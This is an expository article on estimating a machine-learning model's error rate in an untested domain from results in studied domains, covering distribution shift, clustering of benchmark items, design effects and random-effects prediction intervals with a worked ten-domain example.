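# Predicting machine-learning error in new domains from performance in studied domains

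## Studied domains, new domains and what links them

Predicting a machine-learning model's error in a new domain means using test results from some settings to estimate how often the model will be wrong in a setting where nobody has tested it. The problem comes up, for example, when developers test a tumour detector at a few hospitals and then sell it to others, or when biologists train an animal-recognition model on photographs from some cameras and then put up new ones. Clinical statisticians call this problem external validation, economists call it transfer error, and machine-learning researchers call it domain generalization.

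A domain is a setting with its own distribution of inputs and correct answers. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for research on this problem, assigns each domain d a fixed probability distribution P_d over pairs of an input x and a correct answer y. Every test case from the domain is a draw from P_d. The domains are 5 hospitals in the tumour dataset, 323 cameras in the wildlife dataset and 2,586 reviewers in a dataset of product reviews.

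An item is one test case within a domain, such as one scan or one question. The error rate in a domain is the probability that the model gets a fresh item from that domain wrong. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines error more generally as average loss, E[L(Y, f(X))], where f(X) is the model's output and L measures how bad that output is when the right answer is Y. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. Testers have to estimate this rate from a sample because they can't observe it directly. For example, 10 wrong answers out of 200 give an estimate of 5%, with some sampling noise.

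A domain with such a count is a studied domain, and a domain without one is a new domain. There are k studied domains, with m items in each. If only the mix of studied domains changes (more patients from hospital A, fewer from hospital B), a tester can reweight the measured error rates. This doesn't work for a new domain because it has no measured rate.

A domain that supplied training data is a poor stand-in for a new one, because the model has already adapted to it. Researchers therefore run held-out-domain tests, in which they fit the model on all domains but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) describes the clinical version, which medical statisticians call internal-external cross-validation.

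### How one domain differs from another

A distribution shift is a difference between the data distribution on which a model was trained or tested and the one on which it is used. Standard treatments, such as the one in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), distinguish three forms.

- The inputs change, while the right answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). A vision model trained on daytime pictures runs at night.
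- The frequency of the answers changes, while the inputs that go with each answer look as before (label shift, or prior probability shift). A screening model moves from a general practice, where one patient in fifty has the disease, to a specialist clinic, where one in five does.
- The relation between input and answer changes, while the inputs stay the same (concept shift). Two hospitals see identical patients, but one of them diagnoses the disease at a lower blood reading.

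Clinical data show all three. De Jong and colleagues list differences between hospitals or studies in predictor values, in the baseline risk of the outcome, and in the association between predictors and outcome. They attribute differences in that association to factors such as how the outcome is defined and how patients are managed. Answer frequencies can also vary within a single dataset. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) repeatedly divided the people in a dataset of facial expressions into random thirds, and the share of samples showing raised lip corners ranged from 53% to 63% between thirds.

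Which form of shift dominates depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, where people label different images consistently. In tables of records, the relation between inputs and labels often changes, because relevant variables are missing from the table and differ from place to place. Shifts of only one form are probably rare. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is enough for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine them.

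A shift does not always raise the error. Koh and colleagues found large drops in performance on all ten of their datasets, but they had picked the datasets for having such drops. They left out others where the shift did little harm, including one on recognising objects for self-driving cars in different locations. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models with both internal and external tests, and all six did somewhat worse on the external data. One of them, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, raised many more false alarms on older ones.

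### The choice of unit fixes the question

The analyst must decide what counts as a domain, and this decision determines what the test results can predict. For example, in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to recognise six activities from 10,299 short smartphone records of 30 people. When they split the records at random between training and testing, the error was about 2%. When they held out whole people instead, the error was 7% to 9% with all 30 people in the data. The 2% is a fair estimate of the error on further records from people in the training data, but it is far too low for new people.

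Even testing a model on new people may not show how well it will work at a new clinic. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) used walking data from 133 people, 65 of them with Parkinson's disease, recorded on pressure-sensitive walkways at three sites. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.882 for new participants from the pooled sites. It was 0.668 within the one site that had both patients and healthy people, and 0.576 when a model trained at the other two sites was tested there. The case is extreme because one of those two training sites had only patients and the other only healthy people, so a model could score well on the pooled data by recognising the site. The tests at the mixed site also used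 only 35 people, and their uncertainty ranges include chance. Even so, the pooled result would have been a badly misleading estimate of performance at a new site.

The same decision determines how much evidence there is. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people provide 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Repeating the random split many times makes the error estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure error on new people.

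Units can also nest. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) collected data on how people value lotteries from 44 groups of experimental subjects across 14 papers, one of which supplied 30 of the groups. If each group is a domain, a new domain may well come from a paper already in the collection, whereas if each paper is a domain, a new domain has its own experimenters and procedures. Predicting for a new paper will usually be harder than predicting for another group from a paper already studied, but in this case the researchers ran the analysis both ways and got qualitatively similar results.

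The ambiguity also arises within single benchmarks, the standard question sets for testing language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*.

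### Ten studied domains and an eleventh

An invented example makes the rest concrete. Testers have tried a model in ten domains, with 200 items in each.

| Domain | Errors out of 200 | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 6 | 3% |
| 3 | 6 | 3% |
| 4 | 8 | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 6 | 10 | 5% |
| 7 | 12 | 6% |
| 8 | 14 | 7% |
| 9 | 18 | 9% |
| 10 | 32 | 16% |
| All | 120 out of 2,000 | 6% |

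The table lists the domains from best to worst, and their numbers show only that order. More than a quarter of the errors come from domain 10, and without it the overall error rate would be 4.9%. Some of the variation between domains is due to chance, because a sample of 200 items gives only an estimate of a domain's true error rate. The between-domain spread, written τ, is the standard deviation of the true error rates across domains, so it excludes this chance variation.

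Users cannot estimate the expected error in an eleventh domain without some assumption about how that domain relates to the ten in the table.

### Three assumptions that could link them

The strongest candidate is the pooled independent-error assumption, under which every item, whatever its domain, fails independently with the same probability. If this holds, τ is zero, the domain labels carry no information, and the testers have a single sample of 2,000 items. Items from an eleventh domain would also fail with that same probability. The assumption is convenient and often implicit, since anyone who attaches a textbook margin of error to "120 out of 2,000" relies on it. The intraclass correlation and the design effect measure how far grouped data depart from it.

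A weaker assumption lets the domains differ but treats them as exchangeable draws from a common population. Andrews and colleagues describe a two-step sampling process that first draws a domain at random, with its own distribution and number of items, and then draws the items from that distribution. The pooled assumption is the special case in which every domain has the same distribution. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, state the condition for groups such as schools or hospitals, where a group's identity must give no information about whether it is the one awaiting prediction. Items from the same group may resemble one another to any degree. Under this assumption, each of the eleven domains in the example has a one-in-eleven chance of having the highest true error rate (ties aside).

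Exchangeability rules out selection in which domains get studied. Andrews and colleagues point to experiments on household energy saving, where the places that ran them had characteristics associated with larger effects and so were a poor guide to other places. A model's developer could easily introduce similar selection by testing at hospitals that volunteered, which may have newer scanners and tidier records than the hospitals that buy the product later. A user can't detect this from the ten counts in the table, and has to find out separately how the domains came to be on the list to judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

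Without any assumption about how the new domain was chosen, test results from the studied domains put no limit on the new domain's error rate. Even a large supply of inputs from the new domain does not help if their correct answers are unknown. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete knowledge of the studied distribution and of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy in the new domain without further assumptions that fix how inputs relate to answers there.

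In a made-up example, 20 of 100 scans at a studied hospital come from ill patients, and 18 of those show a shadow. Eight of the 80 scans from healthy patients also show one. A model that labels patients ill whenever their scan shows a shadow and healthy otherwise gets 10 of the 100 wrong. At a new hospital, half of the scans show a shadow, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill.

If only the inputs have changed, 8 in every 26 shadows are still false alarms and 2 in every 74 clear scans are still misses, so the error rate is about 17%. If only the frequency of illness has changed, half of the patients must be ill to produce shadows on half of the scans. The model still errs on a tenth of the ill and a tenth of the healthy, so the error rate stays at 10%. If the relation between shadow and illness has changed, any error rate is possible. The unlabelled scans are consistent with all three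 cases, so they cannot determine the error rate on their own. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this kind of impossibility to models that output a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Even with an assumption in hand, "how well will it do elsewhere?" can mean several things. One is the average error over all domains in the population. A company that plans to install its model in a thousand domains cares about this, because the average determines the total number of mistakes. (With unequal numbers of items it also has to decide whether to average over domains or over items. In the example both give 6%.)

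A single hospital is one draw from the population of domains, and its error rate may be far from the average. It needs a range for the error in one new domain, which statisticians call a prediction interval. A regulator may care most about the chance that the error rate in a new domain exceeds an acceptable limit. If the limit is 10%, one of the ten studied domains exceeds it. Populations with the same average can differ in this chance. If every domain has an error rate of 6%, none exceeds the limit, but if half have a rate of 1% and half have a rate of 11%, the average is still 6% and half exceed it.

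Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, answered all three questions for a model of breast cancer mortality, using 7,435 patients from eight countries and holding out one country at a time. One of their measures was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks vary between patients as much as they should. The average slope was 0.99, but the 95% range for a single new country ran from 0.41 to 1.58. They defined good performance as a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 together with a C statistic (a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, related to the AUC) of at least 0.7, and estimated the probability of achieving it in a new country at 0.22. These figures assume that true performance follows a normal distribution across countries, and eight countries are too few to confirm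 that with much confidence. When they adjusted the model to each new country's baseline risk, the probability of good performance rose to 0.67, although the average slope barely changed, from 0.99 to 1.00.

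## Whether errors from different domains can be pooled as independent

Under the pooled independent-error assumption, the ten domains in the example form one sample of n = 2,000 items with a single failure probability, p. The total number of errors X then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n items fail. The testers saw 120 errors, so their estimate of p is 120/2,000 = 0.06. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) = 0.0053, or 0.53 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 5.0% to 7.0%.

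The same assumption has consequences for the ten separate counts, and the testers can check those. If every item fails with probability 0.06, each domain's count should average 12, with a variance of 200 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.28 and so a standard deviation of about 3.4. A homogeneity test adds up the squared distances from 12 and divides by that variance:

Q = Σ (xᵢ − 12)² / 11.28

The ten distances are −8, −6, −6, −4, −2, −2, 0, 2, 6 and 20. Their squares sum to 600, so Q is about 53. If the assumption held, Q would follow roughly a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of domains, because the testers estimated p from the same counts). It would average 9 and reach 53 or more only about three times in a hundred million, so the assumption fails.

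Domain 10 alone contributes 35 of the 53. Q for the other nine is 16.7 on 8 degrees of freedom, which chance would match or exceed about 3% of the time. That is much weaker evidence that the domains differ, but dropping the worst domain after seeing the results makes any collection look more uniform than it is. The testers also have no grounds for dropping it, since the eleventh domain could be like it.

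### What grouping does to the margin of error

Items from the same domain tend to fail together, and this makes an average over them less certain. Suppose that any two items from the same domain have correlation ρ and that items from different domains have none. Each item is then correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the overall average becomes

p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the binomial variance, and the bracket is the design effect. ρ is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) defines as the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group and within-group variances. For items scored right or wrong, this sum is p(1 − p), so ρ = τ²/[p(1 − p)].

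We can calculate all of this from the ten observed error rates. Their squared distances from 6% sum to 0.015, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 0.00167. The standard error of their average is √(0.00167/10), or 1.29 points, compared with 0.53 points under the pooled model. The square of the ratio of these standard errors is the design effect, about 5.9, which also equals Q divided by its degrees of freedom. Solving 1 + 199ρ = 5.9 gives ρ ≈ 0.025. The effective sample size is 2,000/5.9, or about 340 items.

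Even a correlation of 0.025 matters here, because at an average error rate of 6% it corresponds to a τ of about 3.7 percentage points, and because every item shares its domain with 199 others.

The testers estimated the spread from only ten rates, so the multiplier 1.96 is too small. The t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate and gives a multiplier of 2.26. The interval for the mean becomes 6% ± 2.9 points, or 3.1% to 8.9%, nearly three times as wide as the pooled interval. The prediction interval for one new domain, which comes from a random-effects model, is wider still.

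Anglin checked corrections of this kind by simulation. In one setting, a classifier's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, and each person supplied about 30 texts. With 20 people, nominal 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Adding the correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

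A symmetric interval is also a poor fit for a proportion near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals based on the normal approximation understate uncertainty when a language-model test has fewer than a few hundred items, and 340 effective items is not far above that. Anglin's remedy is to multiply the effective sample size by (1.96/2.26)² and use the result in the Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0 and 1. For the ten domains, this gives about 254 items and an interval from 3.7% to 9.6%. This interval is still approximate, because the design effect describes only a variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic.

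### How much grouping matters in real tests

Many benchmarks are built from groups of related questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of 118 rules written by engineers. With 25 items per group, even a weak within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to language-model testing. A clustered standard error adds to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of items in the same group:

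SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is an item's score, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j that share a group. If items in a group tend to be wrong together, the products of their deviations from s̄ tend to be positive, and the standard error grows. The method doesn't require groups of equal size or a separate estimate of ρ. In the ten-domain example it gives 1.22 points, slightly less than the 1.29 above, because it doesn't correct for the small number of domains.

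Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which poses the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises testers to cluster on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever they drew at random to assemble the test. For a claim about new hospitals, that unit is the hospital, even if the scans are also grouped by patient.

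Later measurements show how much ρ varies with the kind of group. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts.

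| Items | Group | Items per group | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | Domain | 200 | 0.025 | 5.9 |
| Answers in *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic (Qiu) | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| MGSM (Miller) | Problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Qiu) | Repository | 20 | 0.034 | 1.6 |

(The MGSM value of ρ follows from the ratio of the two standard errors. The design effects in Qiu's two rows follow from ρ and the group sizes shown.) The top two rows have the same design effect because the row with ten times the ρ has groups a tenth of the size. Repositories are the groups in the table most like real domains, and their ρ is close to that of the invented example. The repository ρ is a median over 129 submitted systems. Most of the systems had values between 0.007 and 0.073, so a value measured on one model may not suit another.

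Qiu also measured how often nominal 95% intervals that assume independence contain the target score. They did so 99% of the time when 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from 100 different templates, but only 51% of the time when the 100 problems came from ten templates. Resampling whole templates, another way to account for grouping, raised this to 85%. The same method achieved only 53% coverage for 40 programming tasks from two repositories and 0% for 40 tasks from a single repository, because a single group contains no information about differences between groups. Widening the intervals with a ρ estimated from other data restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. A tester with only one or two studied domains likewise has to estimate the between-domain spread from other data.

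### More variation than the binomial allows

Statisticians call counts overdispersed when they vary more than a binomial model predicts. The usual model for such counts is the beta-binomial, in which each group draws its own error rate from a beta distribution (a family of distributions between 0 and 1) and its items fail independently at that rate. The variance of a group's count is mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where the factor in square brackets is again the design effect. A beta distribution with parameters of about 2.4 and 37 matches the ten domains and gives a standard deviation of 8.2 errors per domain, compared with 3.4 under the binomial.

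*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) fitted such a model to repeated runs of AI agents on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, and of language models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model fitted both datasets much better than a binomial model did, even though both models allowed for differences in task difficulty. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. The groups here are repeated attempts at one task, so the finding doesn't measure τ between domains, but it does show that independence can also fail within a domain.

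*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) shows that domains can fall into larger groups, in this case by programming language. It tested ten small or inexpensive models on finding 95 known security flaws in eight software projects. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. A pooled success rate would have been a bad forecast for a project in any language that made up a small share of the test set.

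Sometimes the data has no group labels. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray grouped prompts by the similarity of their numerical representations and fitted a hierarchical model to the groups. On tests of resistance to hostile prompts, this reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

The cause of overdispersion can't be determined from the overdispersion alone, though. Qiu grouped the 500 problems of a mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty level, and found ρ = 0.40. The design effect predicted the spread of scores fairly well when the mix of groups varied between draws, but when Qiu held the mix fixed, intervals that assumed independence covered the target 99% of the time. So if domains differ only in their mix of easy and hard items, and the new domain's mix is known, reweighting the measured error rates can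 remove much of the uncertainty.

### When the domains resemble one another

The design effect corrects for similarity among items within a domain, but it still assumes that the domains are independent. Ten hospitals that all bought the same scanner, for example, are not ten independent draws from the population of hospitals.

Suppose the true error rate of each domain has variance σ² and any two domains have correlation r. The average over k domains has variance (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r], by the same algebra as before with domains in place of items. Independent domains would give the same variance if there were

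k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

of them, and this is the effective number of domains. Ten domains with r = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or 2.7. However many domains the testers add, the number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 3.3.

Whether correlation between the studied domains' errors matters depends on the new domain. The error rate of domain i can be written as μ + S + Dᵢ, where μ is the average over the population of domains, S is the effect of something all the studied domains share (such as the scanner), and Dᵢ is the effect particular to domain i. S accounts for a fraction r of the variance in error rate.

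If the eleventh hospital has the same scanner as the other ten, its error rate and their average both contain S. S cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the ten hospitals count as ten independent domains. If the eleventh has a different scanner, its error rate contains S′ instead, and the ten results can't be used to estimate the difference between S and S′. With r = 0.3 and ten studied domains, the variance of the difference between the new domain's error rate and the studied average is 0.77σ² with the same scanner and 1.37σ² with a different one.

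In the invented example, this would raise the typical prediction error from about 3.9 points to about 5.2. The observed spread would be 3.7 points in both cases, because S is identical in all ten domains and cancels when the testers compare them. They can't estimate r from the ten counts either. They have to know what the studied domains have in common and ask whether the new one shares it.

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the variation due to models, scaffolds, tasks and benchmarks in 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects whatever the tester wants to rank. Across benchmarks, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148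 to 0.841 for models alone, whose ranking would have to hold under other scaffolds. A buyer can therefore treat the scaffold's contribution as part of the result only if they will run the model in the scaffold it was tested with. The figures for models alone are quite uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and all the figures concern rankings, not error rates.

Collections of benchmarks also contain fewer distinct tests than the number of benchmarks suggests. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) selected from 54 agent benchmarks one at a time, always taking the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 selections, every remaining benchmark was correlated at 0.7 or higher with one already chosen. *BenchScope* (2026) estimated that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on several benchmarks, behaves like roughly two independent measurements.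 These correlations are across models (a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the other), so they can't be used as r when the question is about one model's error. The 0.7 threshold is also arbitrary, since benchmarks correlated at that level share only about half their variance. Even so, 54 benchmarks almost certainly provide fewer than 54 independent domains.

### Datasets, tasks and the choice of domain

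*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on which grouping to treat as the domain. The researchers tested four language models on 31 data tables covering subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. They turned each of up to 1,000 rows per table into text, left out one column and asked a two-way question about it, such as whether the patient has diabetes. The models saw no labelled examples. The probability a model assigned to one of the answers was its risk score for that row. Each table had one designated outcome, and the researchers created 285 further tasks by asking about other columns, for 316 in all.

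The median AUC on the designated outcomes was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, but some tasks had an AUC above 0.9 and others were at chance or below. Many tables contained both extremes. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for the Llama model. The rest lay between tasks within the same table.

This makes the table, or the subject it covers, a poor choice of domain. A tester might check a model on three columns of a hospital's records and then rely on it for a fourth because it "works on hospital data". Ren and colleagues used a model's average AUC on the other columns of a table to predict its AUC on the designated outcome. The average was a poor predictor for all four models.

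The 19% also shows that tasks can be nearly independent without being predictable. With about ten tasks per table, it implies a design effect of roughly 2.7, so the 316 tasks estimate the average about as precisely as 115 independent ones would, a fairly mild loss. But ρ is low because tasks within a table differ so much, which also makes results on some of them a poor guide to the next.

Some columns are hard to predict from the others by any method, so part of the variation has nothing to do with the model's skill. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, trained on labelled rows from the same task. The share of variance that lies between tables then rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for the Llama model. So the models seem to be better at some subjects than others, relative to what is achievable. The adjustment is of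 limited use for a new task, however, because it requires labelled data from that task, and anyone with such data can measure the model's error directly.

Qiu's programming results went the other way. Allowing for task difficulty lowered the median ρ between repositories from 0.034 to 0.012, probably because difficulty varied to a large extent between repositories, whereas in Ren and colleagues' data it varied mainly within tables. Adjusting for it therefore removed different parts of the variance. The raw figures of 19% and 3.4% are not comparable either, because Qiu's ρ concerns single right-or-wrong outcomes, which are mostly noise, whereas Ren and colleagues analysed the AUC of whole tasks. In the ten-domain example, ρ is 2.5% for single items, but about 83% of the variance in the observed domain error rates is real variation between domains.

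Ren and colleagues also looked for ways to predict a model's success without labels. The best indicator was the spread of its risk scores, since a model that gives nearly every row the same score has usually failed to find a pattern. Across the 31 designated tasks, the standard deviation of the scores explained 60% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for the Llama model. GPT-4o-mini's mean AUC was 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 across all tasks. Another model, which used the whole distribution of scores, did somewhat better when tested on tables it had not been fitted to.

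Asking the models to rate their own ability from a description of the task was much less informative. The ratings were unrelated to performance for the three weaker models. For GPT-4o they were somewhat informative, but less so than the spread of its scores. All these signals had clear exceptions, and the researchers recommend using them to screen out unpromising tasks, then running labelled tests for anything important.

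All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. The researchers also used one fixed style of prompt, didn't let the models reason before answering, and used public data that may have been in the training sets. The newer measurements by Qiu and by Simecek and colleagues cover mathematics, programming and security, so they don't show whether the 19% would hold for a current model on tabular data. They do support the conclusion that the relevant groups have to be found by measurement, because subject labels don't reliably identify them.

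### When pooling is harmless

When each domain has the same number of items, pooling leaves the estimate at 6%, and only the stated uncertainty is wrong, though in some situations the pooled interval is about right.

Pooling gives nearly the right standard error when the studied domains are the only ones that matter. If a company has only ten clinics and has tested them all, its only uncertainty is about further items from those clinics. The standard error is then 0.52 points, slightly below the pooled 0.53. NIST similarly notes that the simple standard error is too large for accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions.

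Errors can also be pooled as independent when each item comes from a different domain, because with m = 1 the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. One scan from each of 2,000 randomly chosen hospitals would justify the interval from 5.0% to 7.0% for the mean, but those scans could not be used to estimate how much hospitals differ.

Pooling also does little damage when (m − 1)ρ is far below 1, as it was for RACE-H. But a nonsignificant homogeneity test doesn't reliably show that (m − 1)ρ is this small. If testers had tried only 20 items in each of the ten domains, with the same true spread between domains, Q would have averaged about 13, below the threshold of 16.9. They would usually have missed a spread that matters a great deal for predicting error in the eleventh domain.

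Grouping of items by domain affects a comparison between two models on the same items less than it affects each model's error rate. A hard domain raises both models' errors, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered every prompt, so widening the margins for comparisons between models would have moved them in the wrong direction. The effect does not fully cancel if one model has a large advantage in some domains and none in others. Miller gives a clustered standard error for the differences in that case.

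## From the spread between studied domains to a range for a new one

The standard error of 1.29 points in the ten-domain example applies only to the average over all domains. To get a range for an eleventh domain, statisticians usually use a random-effects model. They developed it for meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies, but they can also apply it to results from separate hospitals, languages or tasks.

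### The random-effects model

Each domain i has its own true error rate θᵢ, a draw from a population of domains with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The testers observe a rate yᵢ, which differs from θᵢ by sampling noise eᵢ because they have tried only m items:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

In the usual version both θᵢ and eᵢ follow normal distributions.

The ten observed rates vary for both reasons, so their spread overstates τ. Since the noise is independent of the true rates, the two variances add up, and the testers can recover τ² by subtraction. The observed rates have a variance of 16.7 squared percentage points. Sampling noise for 200 items at an error rate of 6% has a variance of 6 × 94 / 200, or 2.8. So

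τ² ≈ 16.7 − 2.8 = 13.9

and τ is about 3.7 percentage points. When domains differ a lot in size, the testers also have to weight them, and de Jong and colleagues recommend two standard methods for this, restricted maximum likelihood and Paule-Mandel.

Noise can be a much smaller part of the total. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four small language models reading questions in several languages and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched a reference answer. The standard deviation between languages ranged from 5 to 12 points across the models. The noise within a language averaged 0.7 to 1.5 points, so subtracting it hardly changes the estimate of τ.

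The subtraction works badly when each domain has few items. With 20 items per domain in the invented example, the noise variance would be 28, twice the real variance between domains. In about a quarter of such tests, the observed variance would fall below 28 by chance. The estimate of τ² would then be negative, and analysts set negative estimates to zero.

### The prediction interval

The testers' best guess for a new domain is their estimate of the mean, μ̂. The gap between the new domain's true error rate and this guess has two parts:

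θ_new − μ̂ = (θ_new − μ) + (μ − μ̂)

The first part is the new domain's own deviation from the population mean, and its variance is τ². The second is the error in the estimated mean, and its variance is the squared standard error. The new domain had no influence on μ̂, so the two parts are independent and

prediction variance = τ² + SE(μ̂)²

In the example this is 13.85 + 1.67 = 15.5, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

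The squared standard error is (τ² + s²)/k, where s² is the noise variance, so it shrinks towards zero as the testers add domains, while τ² does not. With thousands of studied domains the testers would know μ almost exactly, but the 95% range for the next domain would still extend 7.3 points to either side of μ. To narrow that range they need information about the new domain itself. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows this limit in a model that includes a separate adjustment for each hospital. When the researchers applied the model to 626 patient stays in 20 hospitals that had supplied no training data, they had to leave the adjustment out because they had nothing to estimate it from.

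Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed the interval that most analysts now use:

μ̂ ± t₍k−2₎ × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

Here τ̂ is the estimate of τ. As in the interval for the mean, the multiplier comes from a t distribution, but with k − 2 degrees of freedom instead of k − 1. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) explains that 2 is subtracted because the analyst estimates two quantities, the mean and the spread, from the same data. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of this t distribution ad hoc.

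For ten domains the multiplier is 2.31, and the interval is 6% ± 9.1 points, or −3.1% to 15.1%. The confidence interval for the mean was only 3.1% to 8.9%. (Both concern true error rates. If the testers later try 200 items in the eleventh domain, the observed rate will contain fresh sampling noise, so they should add another 2.8 to the variance before judging whether the prediction held.)

### How well a few domains determine τ

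An estimate of τ from ten domains is quite uncertain. If the observed rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 2.3 to 7.3 points. If τ were 7.3 points, an interval of ± 9.1 points would contain only about 79% of new domains. The t multiplier compensates for the uncertainty in τ on average over many collections of studied domains, but not necessarily for the particular collection being used. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution for this reason, even when the average coverage is about right.

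With fewer domains the multiplier rises quickly, to 3.2 for five domains, 4.3 for four and 12.7 for three. With two domains, no degrees of freedom remain, so the formula gives no interval. De Jong and colleagues warn that with fewer than ten clusters (their word for domains), no available method estimates the spread reliably.

Simulations are somewhat more encouraging. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) accounted for uncertainty about τ throughout the calculation. Their 95% intervals typically achieved the right coverage with more than three studies, while versions that ignored this uncertainty typically did not. This is consistent with the warning from de Jong and colleagues, because an interval can achieve the right coverage by being very wide.

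A narrow interval from a handful of domains should therefore arouse suspicion. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) compared several methods on 5,000 simulated collections of 5 or 10 studies for each scenario. The methods with poor coverage tended to give the shorter intervals. These simulations also drew the true effects from a normal distribution, so they don't show what happens when real domains follow a different distribution.

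### Redoing the calculation on log-odds

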